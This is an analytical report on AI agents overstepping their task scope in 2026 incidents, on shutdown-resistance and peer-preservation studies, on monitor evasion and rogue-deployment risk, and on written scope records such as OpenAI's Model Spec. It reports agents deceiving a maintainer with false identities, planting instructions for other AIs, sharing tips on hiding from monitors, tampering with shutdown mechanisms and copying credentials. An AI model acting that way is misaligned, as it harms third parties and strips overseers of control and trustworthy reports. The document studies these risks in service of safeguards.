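Later that month, agents in Britain overreached while using internet access that testers had allowed them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was comparing two simulated computer networks. It ran seven models on them, 122 times in total, and asked each agent to break in and find a protected piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had switched off the developers' filters against hacking and left the internet open so that agents could download tools.

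AISI found 19 actions outside the scope of the test, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The five other models took none in their 44 runs combined. Even within this test, the figures are not rates for independent runs, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with accounts and material that later agents found and used.

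In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. This required a maintainer's approval, so the agent researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused. Agents also sent harmful files to real people and planted instructions for other AI systems to find. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but it acknowledged that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being alert.

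AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped all the runs within an hour. Nobody had set up live monitoring of the test. AISI attributes the behaviour partly to persistence on a difficult task. Some of the prompts also contained mistakes that led agents to believe, wrongly, that they could not succeed within the intended scope. These mistakes cannot fully explain the behaviour, because agents also overreached in some runs where they had everything they needed for the intended solution.

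AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone, since it had not thought models with safety training would need that instruction. A professional hired to break into a practice network would take the restriction for granted. It is unclear whether the agents did, or whether they always knew that the people were real, and AISI's analysis of their beliefs has so far given mixed results. An agent that thought the maintainer was fictional would have made a different mistake from one that knowingly deceived a real person, but the maintainer would have faced the same attack in either case.

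### Whether agents were only doing what they were told

Some researchers find these incidents easy to explain. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. In her view, talk of rogue AI can hide the human decisions that made the incidents possible. This is a reasonable objection to reading too much into the AISI and Hugging Face cases, in which testers had told agents to attack software and removed safeguards.

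In the other incidents, nobody had asked the agents to hack. The agent that tried to reach the internet on 8 May was filling in a spreadsheet, the model that left its sandbox to use GitHub was working on a training contest, and Sol took credentials to keep a data job running. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety company Apollo Research, emphasised in the same article that agents from several developers had repeatedly chosen unauthorised routes that looked useful. He also thinks the science is too immature to show whether such behaviour is inevitable.

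Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, objected to treating the cases as one phenomenon. OpenAI's agents found their own way onto the internet, AISI gave its agents access on purpose, and Anthropic and Meta had connected models by accident in other tests. Meta's model went on to exploit a weakness at another company. Martin thought the common failure was a lack of monitoring. That fits the AISI case, but OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and its staff let the test continue.

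### Why a list of incidents gives no rate

METR keeps a public catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, of cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. In June 2026, before the July incidents, it contained 44 cases. METR scores each case for overreach (how far the agent knowingly exceeded its scope) and deception (what it did to hide its actions). Twenty-five cases involved both. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection, but no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from the logs. The agents that attacked Hugging Face tried harder to tamper with evidence. They altered some logs, and at least 7% of the records investigators examined contained small tests of a way to fake the results of commands. The investigators saw no sign that agents had managed to edit the original records.

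The catalogue shows what agents can do, but it can't show how often they do it, because nobody knows how many runs could have produced an incident. The incidents are also a selected group. Eighteen came from METR's own tests, where it picked the most interesting of more than 100 cheating solutions. Companies supplied two anonymously. The other 24 came from public documents, including 21 from Anthropic's system cards. Anthropic publishes detailed accounts of its models' misbehaviour, so its large share doesn't show that its models misbehave more than others.

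Suppose two companies each run a million agent tasks. At the first, agents overreach in 1 task out of 10,000, causing 100 incidents. The company detects half of them and publishes a fifth of those it detects, so ten appear in the catalogue. At the second, agents overreach ten times as often, causing 1,000 incidents, but the company detects a tenth of them and publishes a hundredth of those, so only one appears in the catalogue. A reader who counted entries would wrongly conclude that the first company's agents overreach more often.

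The same problem affects comparisons over time, since the number of entries can rise because agents overreach more often, because people use them more or because companies look harder. OpenAI's comparison of Sol with GPT-5.5 avoids much of this problem by starting both models from the same points in the same sessions and using the same monitor for both. It supports only the conclusion that one model overreached more often than another in one company's coding work, but it is better evidence of a trend than any number of separate incidents.

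## From exceeding a task to catastrophic risk

A single copied credential or escaped test run is far from catastrophic, but many such acts could add up to a loss of human control, where people can no longer stop or correct the agents. For agents that pursue ordinary tasks, this would take four steps: the resources and authority they gain outlast the task, later runs reuse them, the gains accumulate across many agents, and agents protect them from removal.

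### How far agents have gone

The resources and authority an agent gains easily outlast its task, because a copied password or an open account remains after the run unless someone removes it. Agents left accounts behind in the UK tests, and one of the blocked agents that Jha and colleagues studied saved instructions for later agents. Both sources focus on what agents did during a run and do not show how often something left behind still works a month later.

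The best evidence of reuse comes from DseWiki, a largely dormant German wiki about programming that anyone can edit. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had used it as a message board for about two months. Independent researchers found more than 15,000 edits in which agents shared tips on cheating in evaluations, hacking and hiding from human monitors. Willison inferred from the messages that the agents' tasks had a time limit, which would explain why ready-made answers were so useful to them. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) put the number of agents in the thousands and reported that volunteers had since found more such sites.

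So gains can add up across agents even if each agent works only on its own task. On the wiki, though, the gains were mostly answers and know-how, and none of these reports describes a growing stock of money or computing power. Agents also do not always cooperate, as Anthropic found no coordination between them in four incidents where Claude models broke into real systems during hacking exercises.

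The agents on the wiki also protected what they had built. When moderators began deleting pages in June, one agent directed the others to a backup page. Activity then stopped abruptly, apparently because OpenAI had found out and shut the agents down. It resumed only briefly in early July. The agents had adapted to volunteers who deleted pages one at a time, which is much easier than resisting a shutdown by the company that runs them.

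### When gains would keep growing

A simple calculation shows why reuse and protection matter so much. Suppose that agents leave behind a new gains per day, such as working passwords, and that each existing gain leads to b more per day, as when a password opens an account that holds other passwords. People find and remove a share d of all gains each day. The stock S then changes each day by

a + (b − d)S.

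If d is larger than b, the stock settles at a/(d − b). Otherwise it keeps growing.

| New gains per day (a) | Further gains from each existing one (b) | Share removed per day (d) | Where the stock settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10% | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 10% | 20 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 10% | 20 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 10% | 100 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 4% | Never; it eventually doubles about every 70 days |

Doubling the number of overreaching agents doubles the gains they leave. But if agents protect their gains well enough to push the removal rate, d, below the rate of reuse, the stock of gains grows without limit. Nobody has measured these rates, and they would not stay constant in practice. A company that discovers the problem can shut down every agent involved, which raises d to nearly 100% as long as the agents cannot prevent the shutdown.

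### Whether agents interfere with being shut down

Palisade Research, an AI safety group, tested this with thirteen models. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes the design. The models worked through a list of maths problems, requesting each new one. Partway through, they learned that the next request would shut them down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

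An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced resistance to 2% of runs for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when told to comply even if this interrupted the task, and in 2% when told that allowing the shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar test of Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs of each version. Its measure was stricter: the model complied only if it immediately made the request that would shut it down. Looking around first or trying to hand in its answers early counted as failure. The model complied in 7% of runs with no advance warning and in 84% when the prompt warned it and told it to comply. When the prompt also stated that shutdown took priority over the maths, it complied every time, even in a version where a newer model would wipe and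 replace it. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time with the same wording.

DeepMind's researchers then scheduled the shutdown for after the model had submitted its answers, and all three models complied in every run. This is good evidence that the models had resisted shutdown in order to finish the task. Palisade's researchers also attribute the resistance largely to something like a drive to complete tasks.

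The two teams disagreed more about how well clear instructions work. Palisade's clarified prompts did not eliminate resistance, and when DeepMind tried them, they worked less well than DeepMind's own wording. Models therefore seem quite sensitive to phrasing. Even a model that complies in all 1,000 runs could still resist in as many as 3 in 1,000 over the long term. In a third of the runs where Gemini failed to comply without a warning, it considered whether the shutdown message was part of the challenge.

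Thorstad gives four reasons for not treating Palisade's results as evidence of catastrophic risk. The task involved no significant harm, it was a single study of a single task, most of the resistance that remained after clearer instructions came from one model, and DeepMind's wording eliminated the resistance in the models DeepMind tested. These are good reasons to doubt that today's models have a general urge to survive, but they are less reassuring about agents at work. A user has to think of giving such an instruction in advance, and many users will instead tell the agent not to stop until it has finished. DeepMind's models complied readily after finishing their task, but an agent with an open-ended goal, such as always keeping a place in a gym class, never finishes.

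In further experiments, models protected other models from shutdown. Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* describes models inflating test scores, tampering with shutdown mechanisms and copying a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) elsewhere. The models often did this without any explicit incentive, so task persistence may not explain it. University of California researchers suggested to Fortune (2026) that the models may be imitating the way people protect one another. If models also protected other models in real work, they would weaken any safeguard in which one AI model decides whether to stop another.

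### Whether current agents could hold out

METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covers February and March 2026, is the broadest outside assessment of whether agents could sustain such behaviour. METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information about how the companies used them. It considered whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs on its own without human knowledge or permission.

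According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a deployment of significant size from an active investigation, or kept it going if the company made shutting it down a high priority. Agents could complete some software projects that would take an expert weeks, but they were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent. They routinely overreached or deceived people to finish hard tasks, or to appear to have finished them. But METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios.

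This assessment depends partly on people being able to read agents' reasoning. A METR researcher spent time inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes. Models write down their reasoning on hard tasks, so METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to evade monitoring this way.

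That safeguard has since looked weaker. According to Nolan, OpenAI found that the written reasoning of its newer model, Astra, reveals substantially less about possible misbehaviour. Anthropic used the records of its hacking incidents to test monitors that read an agent's reasoning, and they would have missed the worst incident. The agent repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, and the monitors treated that claim as true.

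METR warned that more robust rogue deployments would become substantially more plausible within months. By November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the relevant abilities were growing fast and becoming harder to measure. The Hugging Face attack in July fits METR's earlier picture fairly well, since hundreds of agents cooperated for days without OpenAI's knowledge but did not survive once OpenAI discovered them. The attack cannot show how a stronger group of agents would fare.

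In a newer assessment of its own models, published in August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rests partly on the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the separate claims in Anthropic's report would support "very low", but that Anthropic chose the higher rating because it had become less certain.

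Mowshowitz accepts much of this for current models but thinks the analysis is too narrow because it focuses on intentional harm. An agent can also do serious damage as a side effect of pursuing another goal, as OpenAI's agents did. He also doubts that Anthropic would notice trouble in time, because it overlooked about 141,000 test runs with possible internet access until it searched its records after OpenAI's incident.

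In November, METR reviewed a different part of Anthropic's report, on the risks of AI systems automating AI research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but judges it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Britain's AISI gave no comparable rating of overall risk in its incident report. According to SoftwareSeni, a software company, AISI described the July behaviour as the first time that risks of autonomy and deception had appeared "this clearly, without specific prompting, in the real-world".

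### Early power-seeking or poor judgement

People who agree on these facts still disagree about what today's overreach will lead to. Some see it as an early form of power-seeking. One reader argued in a reply to DeepMind's post that a model which blocks its own shutdown to finish a maths test is already reasoning as the theory of instrumental convergence predicts, and need only notice that the same step would help with many other tasks. Explicit instructions outweigh this reasoning for now, but developers cannot forbid every harmful step that might be useful, and the reader expected training on longer tasks to strengthen this reasoning.

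Another commenter objected that the experiment supports only a narrower conclusion, because a model may work out that shutdown would interrupt one particular task without having any general tendency to preserve itself. The first commenter replied that general self-preservation is the same reasoning applied to more tasks. The disagreement is about whether models will extend the reasoning this way, which the shutdown tests cannot settle because every run contained only one task.

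Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, predicts in issue 472 of his newsletter *Import AI* (Clark, 2026) that more capable agents will increasingly create their own ways to communicate and form ad hoc collectives. He worries that this could make it easier for them to develop misaligned goals. The message boards support his prediction about communication and collectives. There is little evidence yet that these lead to misaligned goals, though some agents in the Hugging Face attack risked failing their own tests to gather information for the others.

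The opposing view is that agents misjudge what they are permitted to do, and that training can correct this. The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic's analysis of its four incidents. All four took place in hacking exercises whose prompts said there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In the worst incident, Mythos 5 needed an email account to publish software, and it looked for money to pay for the phone number the account required. It eventually published malicious software in a public repository, and used credentials from one of the 15 systems that installed it to enter a real security company's database.

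Everything the agent sought served the next step of its exercise. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight in any of the incidents. It attributed the behaviour to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify continuing. It also searched about 481 million records of other runs for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the search flagged, and found no further cases of similar severity.

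Some of Anthropic's experiments support the idea that poor judgement about permission caused the failure. Another model, Opus 4.7, had attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. When Anthropic reran parts of the incident with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Newer models also do better. In a simulated exercise that could only be solved by going outside the permitted scope, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Biased reasoning became less common when Anthropic did more alignment training.

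Other results are evidence against a simple misunderstanding. Clearer signs that the systems were real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic found no single cause in the model's training, and its pre-release tests had not revealed a problem this severe. A rate of 30% also means the problem is far from fixed. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the exercise was simulated, which it was, so they might behave better or worse on real systems.

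On balance, the evidence so far suggests that individual agents exceed their tasks through poor judgement rather than a desire for power, because they seldom seek anything that is no use for their task. Poor judgement could still lead to a loss of control. The agents on the German wiki built up shared resources and protected them without needing such a desire.

### Whether long tasks make agents too erratic

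A third view is that agents will become less consistent as their tasks get longer, which would make sustained accumulation less likely. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by having models repeat the same tasks, usually at least 30 times each. They divided the models' error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error in a model's average result, and variance measures how much its results differ between attempts. Incoherence here is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 for a model that always gives the same wrong answer and 1 for a model whose errors cancel out on average.

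They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, software bugs and questions about safety. Errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. The greater difficulty of long tasks only partly explains this. When they split the attempts at each science question or bug at the median length, the longer attempts were substantially more incoherent, although the two groups were about equally successful.

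Larger models were not consistently more coherent. In the Qwen3 family, they were more coherent on easy questions but tended to be less coherent on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that minimises a mathematical function step by step. As these models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, so they learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably. They conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

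The measure does not directly show whether an agent pursues a goal within a single run. For the software bugs, suppose a model passes a given test in a share p of its attempts. Its average squared error is 1 − p, of which the bias part is (1 − p)² and the variance part is p(1 − p), so its incoherence is p. The same formula works if passing the test means staying in scope. An agent that overreaches in three runs out of ten has an incoherence of 0.7, even if it pursues its task persistently in all ten. Anthropic's agents worked on their exercises for 10 to 34 hours.

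Some overreach is also highly consistent. In *Unfinished-Bench*, gpt-oss-120b broke documented rules in 89.7% of tasks under pressure to finish. By this formula, its incoherence was at most about 0.1, so its failures were mostly bias. Hägele and colleagues expect failures like these where training rewards the wrong thing, and warn that bias would then come to dominate as models improve. They believe their own tasks had no meaningful flaw of this kind, but a reward for finishing tasks that ignores overreach clearly has one.

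Even truly erratic agents could do great damage. Suppose an agent takes an irreversible action, such as deleting a hospital's only copy of its records, in one run out of 1,000. Its incoherence is 0.999, yet a million runs would produce about 1,000 such actions. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several answers to a question reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers. But averaging is usually impractical for actions in the world, because runs that leave the records alone don't restore records deleted in another run.

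Incoherence protects better against plans that need many steps to go right. If a plan has 50 steps and an agent has a 95% chance of completing each one, the whole plan succeeds about 8% of the time. If the agent can notice each failed step and retry it once, the chance rises to about 88%. Persistence therefore makes up for much of an agent's unreliability when the agent is gathering passwords or accounts, where a failed attempt may have no consequences. It helps much less with hiding from an investigation, because one failed step may alert the investigators.

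## Stating the scope of a task

The most direct protection against overreach is to tell the agent what its task covers. Users seldom do this in detail, so agents infer most of the scope from a short request and from what they find as they work, and they often get it wrong. A written scope helps, but how much depends on where the user puts it, whether it covers what the agent may do when it meets an obstacle, and who can change it.

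### How well agents infer an unstated scope

Qu and colleagues tested whether a written scope makes a difference by running 76 tasks in Claude Code with three models. Each task had two versions of its prompt, which were identical except that only one contained a block headed "Scope of consent".

| Model in Claude Code | Overeager runs with the scope stated | Overeager runs without it |
|---|---|---|
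| GLM-4.6 | 0 of 76 (0.0%) | 13 of 76 (17.1%) |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3 of 76 (3.9%) | 16 of 76 (21.1%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 of 76 (3.9%) | 12 of 76 (15.8%) |

The increase was statistically significant for all three models, though least clearly for Sonnet 4.6. Qu and colleagues concluded that test designers who spell out the limits in the prompt are measuring how well an agent follows a written list, which is easier than working out the limits for itself. Users, however, want the agent to have the easier task.

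The size of the benefit is much less certain. The tasks were a small, hand-picked set, and when Qu and colleagues changed the random seed, MiniMax-M2.7's overreach rate without the scope block dropped from 21.1% to 6.6%. In their main benchmark of 500 tasks, they varied how explicitly each task indicated its limits, along with four other features such as prompt style and the number of distractions. GLM-4.6 overreached in 14.4% of runs with no indication, 12.2% with a hint in the project's notes and 11.8% with an explicit statement. MiniMax-M2.7's rate was 13.2% with no indication and 10.1% with an explicit statement.

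Neither drop is statistically significant. But each group had fewer than 170 tasks, so the GLM-4.6 results are compatible with anything from an increase of about 5 percentage points to a drop of about 10. Qu and colleagues attribute the smaller effect to variation in the other features. That explanation works only if a stated scope helps less under some of the added conditions, such as when a task offers fewer chances to overreach.

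Other experiments are more encouraging, provided the user states the limit in the request itself. In *Unfinished-Bench*, agents broke a rule far less often when the user stated it than when it appeared in an internal document. Many agents evidently treat a limit as more binding when it comes from the user than when it comes from a file.

Agents also miss some kinds of limit far more often than others. Qu and colleagues broke down one repeat of the main benchmark by the kind of overreach each task invited. In the runs designed to test for each kind, agents using five models in Gemini CLI exposed personal data 60% of the time, overstepped when changing settings 42% of the time and bypassed a safety check 35% of the time. They were never scored as wrongly taking administrator rights. A user with time to write only a few lines about limits might therefore start with personal data, settings and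 safety checks.

However, all of these tasks could be completed by permitted means. In tests by Jha and colleagues, when GPT-5 could not open a protected file, it sought or used elevated rights in almost half of the runs. If a task may hit an obstacle, its scope needs to cover logins and permissions too.

The published rates are probably a little too high. Two people relabelled 50 of the runs, 25 of which the automatic scoring had flagged as overeager. They judged 19 of those 25 to be overeager, and none of the other 25. All six false alarms came from one type of task, involving files that may change between a check and the action that follows it.

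### Harnesses that ask before continuing

A harness can partly make up for an unstated scope by asking the user. OpenHands, which asks, had by far the lowest rates of overreach in the main benchmark. Asking did not seem to prevent agents from finishing their work, since they completed 74.8% of tasks in OpenHands and between 69.9% and 73.5% in the other harnesses. This comparison somewhat favors OpenHands, because Qu and colleagues allowed it ten minutes per task instead of five and excluded the runs that still went over time.

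OpenHands was better in some respects, but when asked to clean up files, agents overreached more often in OpenHands (20% of runs) than in Claude Code (8%). Both figures come from at most a few dozen runs.

A follow-up study, *SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), gives more reason for doubt. It paired four coding agents with five models, ran each pair 500 times and found overeager behaviour in 19.51% of runs. This time the highest rate, 57.2%, came from OpenHands with GLM-5, and the lowest, 4.8%, came from Gemini CLI with GPT-5.3-Codex.

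None of these figures estimates how often agents overreach in ordinary work, because SNARE deliberately gives more runs to conditions where overreach seems likely. It tracks 120 combinations of a type of overreach and a way of expressing permission. Permission may be granted or refused, explicitly or by implication, or not mentioned at all. For each combination, SNARE starts with a probability distribution in which every rate of overreach is equally likely, and updates it after each run. The distribution's average is 67% if three of the first four runs show overreach, and 17% if none do. To choose the next runs, SNARE draws a random rate from each distribution and favours the combinations with the highest rates. Every type of overreach still gets at least 15 of the 500 runs.

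SNARE also adds one or two small nudges towards overreach to each task, and it counts files that the agent adds or deletes without being asked. Any of these differences, or the different models, could explain why OpenHands did so well in one benchmark and so badly in the other. In SNARE, the harness accounted for 56% of the variation between harness-model pairs and the model for 21%. The remaining 23% came from how particular harnesses and models interact, so a harness that restrains one model may not restrain another.

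One of the SNARE tasks also shows that an implied scope can be disputed. The user asks the agent to move an old database to a new structure and reuse the existing configuration. In the example Qu and colleagues describe, all four agents opened a settings file containing live credentials and copied the credentials into their output. The researchers count opening the file as out of scope. A user who asked the agent to reuse the configuration might disagree, though few would want live passwords in a new file. One sentence in the request, such as "refer to passwords by name and never copy them", would have settled the question.

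### The scope record in OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec required a task's scope to cover sub-goals, side effects and the points at which the assistant would pause. The scope could come from a product's design, as when a coding assistant has a setting that lets it apply changes automatically. For complex tasks, the assistant and the user could negotiate the scope, much as a consulting firm submits a statement of work.

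The assistant could pursue only goals that its instructions stated or logically required. If a user was having trouble with a colleague, for example, the assistant could suggest ways to raise the matter but could not message the colleague on its own initiative. This limit rules out much of the overreach in the experiments, where agents wrote to strangers because a reply might have helped.

OpenAI's examples of side effects included spending money, sending emails, deleting files, expanding permissions and delegating work. The assistant had to keep side effects proportionate to the task and prefer actions it could easily undo. If a user asked it to delete old promotional emails, it would offer to archive them instead. Before an irreversible step, it might make a backup or do a trial run.

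Every question an agent asks takes up the user's time. A rough rule is to ask when the chance that the user would object to a step, multiplied by the loss if they do, exceeds the value of the time the question takes. If there is a 5% chance that the user would object and undoing the step would cost $200, a question is worth up to $10 of the user's time. If the step could destroy $20,000 worth of work, a one-in-2,000 chance of an objection justifies the same $10 question.

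OpenAI suggested keeping the scope in a record called ScopeOfAutonomy, so that the platform running the agent could check and enforce it. Its example of such a record had five fields:

- `allowed_tools`, the tools the assistant may use
- `latest_time`, a deadline
- `max_cost`, a spending limit
- `tool_constraints`, conditions on how it may use the tools
- `additional_details`, free text for everything else

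A program can check the name of a tool, the time and the amount spent without understanding the task. But most decisions about sub-goals and pauses are in the record's free text, which a model has to interpret. A program can therefore enforce only part of the scope, and the rest depends on judgement.

Every scope also needed a shutdown timer. When the timer ran out, the assistant had to stop acting until someone confirmed a new scope. A run that has gone wrong usually continues until a person notices, but a timer stops it even if nobody does.

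An assistant needed explicit authorisation to start sub-agents. It had to ensure that they, and any sub-agents they started, worked under the same scope and followed later changes to it, including an order to stop. These rules close an obvious loophole, but none of the record's five fields is for a running total of spending, which the agents must share for a cost limit to hold. For example, if an assistant with a limit of $100 starts four sub-agents and gives each an exact copy of its record, the five agents could spend $500.

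For a persistent agent, the requirement to get explicit authorisation before acquiring resources matters more than the ban on pursuing them as an end in itself. GPT-5.6 Sol copied credentials to keep a data job running, so it could have respected that ban and still overreached. The authorisation rule clearly covers such a case, but it only works if the model follows it, and OpenAI acknowledged that its production models did not yet fully reflect the Spec.

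### What changed in October 2026

The version that OpenAI published on 29 October 2026 repeats that acknowledgement, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). It reorganises the guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI dropped most of the detailed guidance on style. Mowshowitz found that the red-line principles, such as the commitment that humanity should control how AI is used, did not change.

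In a change that directly affects scopes, OpenAI moved the principle of controlling side effects from the root level, which nobody can override, to the user level, which users and developers can override explicitly. Mowshowitz was sad to see this, but reported Claude Opus's view that it changes nothing in practice because of what users could already do.

That is probably right when the side effects only affect the user's own files or money, but it is less reassuring when they fall on someone else. In the gym case, the man would have gained from waiving the principle, and the customer who lost a place in the queue would have had no say. Minimising harm is still one of the five values, but it is a more general protection than a rule against unnecessary side effects.

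OpenAI kept a related rule at the root level that a model should treat the side effects of its actions as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test. In the worst of Anthropic's incidents, the agent repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation while attacking real systems. A model that followed OpenAI's rule could not have used that belief as a reason to continue.

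The new version also addresses agents that act on what they think the user would want. A model should consider how the user might respond to information they have overlooked, and it may raise that information with them. But it should not treat its prediction of what the user might eventually decide as a decision already made. So even if Sol had correctly predicted that its user would approve of copying the credentials, it would still have had to ask.

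A new section of the Spec on human oversight requires models to remain correctable, make errors and risks visible, and not evade monitoring or shutdown. Mowshowitz welcomed it, but criticised many of the new examples elsewhere in the Spec, in which several considerations all point to the same answer. Such examples teach a model little about hard cases, which agents often face when they meet an unforeseen obstacle.

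Mowshowitz also contrasts the Spec, which remains a set of principles and rules of action, with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which emphasises character and virtue. The two approaches suit different parts of a scope. A rule works well for a spending limit, because anyone can tell whether an agent has exceeded it. But no list of rules can cover every file or offer of help an agent may come across, so how the agent handles these depends more on the model's character.

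### A scope record for a data-retrieval task

Suppose an analyst at a city transport office asks an agent to collect the monthly bus passenger counts for 2025 from the office's shared drive. The request leaves it open whether the agent may search other folders, estimate a missing month or write to a bus depot. A record with OpenAI's five fields could settle these questions:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
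| `allowed_tools` | Read files, write a spreadsheet, send messages to the analyst |
| `tool_constraints` | Read only the folder "Passenger counts 2025". Write only one new file, in the analyst's own folder. Use only the login provided, and do not change any permissions. |
| `latest_time` | 5 p.m. today |
| `max_cost` | $5 |
| `additional_details` | Enter one figure per month from the official files, without estimates. If a month is unavailable, leave it blank, note the reason and go on. A table with gaps counts as finished. Do not start sub-agents. Ask before doing anything this record does not cover. |

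The time and cost entries are only examples, since choosing good limits is a separate problem. The sentence about gaps may be the most useful. The analyst agrees in advance to accept a table with gaps, which gives an honest report of failure some value. In the retry model, this makes an agent stop sooner.

The agent finds eleven monthly files but none for July. It can check the folder for the July figure in another file, such as a quarterly summary. If the figure isn't there, the agent leaves July blank, notes that the file is missing and moves on. It does not search the rest of the drive or write to the depot, though many agents in the experiments might have.

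**A denied permission.** The October file exists, but the agent's login cannot open it. The agent might try once more in case the fault is temporary. It doesn't need to work out whether someone locked the file on purpose, because the record forbids using other logins or changing permissions either way. This avoids the mistake agents made in the locked-file tests, where they tended to assume the protection was a fault. The agent leaves October blank and tells the analyst that the file is locked.

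The case is harder if the same folder contains a file called "October backup" that opens normally. Read literally, the record lets the agent use it. But whoever locked the October file may have wanted to restrict the figures, and the backup may be open only by mistake. In its 2025 text, OpenAI told models to follow the spirit of their instructions as well as the letter, and to consider the plausible wishes of third parties. The agent should therefore leave the backup closed and ask the analyst about it. The first four fields would not stop an agent from opening it, because the folder and the tool are both permitted.

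A colleague notices that October is missing and leaves a note in the folder offering the agent an administrator login that would open every file on the drive. The colleague may mean well, but the agent reads the note through a tool, and under OpenAI's 2025 text, anything a model reads that way has no authority of its own. Only the original user or developer could approve a wider scope, so the agent should pass the offer on to the analyst and not use the login.

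The analyst may not be able to accept the offer either, because lending out an administrator account is probably up to the IT department. A better solution is to ask the owner of the October file to share it. The analyst can then tell the agent that it may read this one file until 5 p.m. This adds a single file to the scope, whereas the administrator login would have given the agent access to the whole drive to fill one cell of a table. The new permission also expires with the rest.

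### Where a stated scope fails

No record can anticipate everything an agent may encounter, so the agent needs a rule for situations it doesn't cover. An agent that may do anything the record doesn't forbid can overreach in those situations. It is safer to require the agent to ask before doing anything the record doesn't allow, as in the example above, but the agent will then ask a great many questions if the record is vague.

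OpenAI warned in 2025 that making users confirm trivial actions could teach them to approve everything automatically. Suppose a user reads ten requests a day carefully and approves the rest at a glance, and one of the day's requests would exceed what the user wants. If the agent makes ten requests, the user will read that one carefully, but if it makes 100, the chance falls to 10%. OpenAI therefore wanted a scope to settle the most consequential uncertainties at the start and to prevent unnecessary questions later. An approval classifier can make some of the routine decisions, but it also makes errors.

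Instructions can also conflict. Under the chain of command, a developer's instruction outranks a user's, and a later instruction replaces an earlier one from the same source. Suppose a developer tells the agent to persist until the task is complete, and the user's scope includes a 5 p.m. deadline. The agent might conclude that the developer's instruction overrides the deadline.

That would misread the 2025 text, because a general instruction to persist is hardly an explicit change to the agreed scope. But the mistake is easy to make, because the same passage makes the duty to respect a scope "subject to the chain of command". Developers can prevent it by writing persistence prompts that refer to the scope, as OpenAI's current guidance does. Similarly, a user who writes "Do whatever it takes" could seem to cancel limits they set in an earlier message, and the agent should ask before assuming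 so.

OpenAI's 2025 Spec notes that a ChatGPT conversation can grow too long for the model to process. ChatGPT then keeps only part of it, giving priority to the newest and most relevant content, and the user may not know which parts the model can still see. A scope stated only once, at the start of a long run, could therefore be lost. This is a good reason to keep the record outside the conversation and show it to the model again as the run continues. Doing so might also help when a model forgets instructions, as OpenAI found its long-running model did, but not when an agent remembers a limit and decides to ignore it.

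An agent may also assume that permission given for one task applies to later ones. Many agents remember earlier conversations, so an agent that was once allowed to use a payment card or read a colleague's folder may think it still is. The 2026 Model Spec addresses this problem in a new section on context. As KIberblick describes it, a model should not treat a one-off request as a lasting preference unless the user has said that it is one. The model should distinguish what the user said from what it inferred, and should not use information merely because it is available. An inferred preference can never override an explicit instruction of the same or higher rank.

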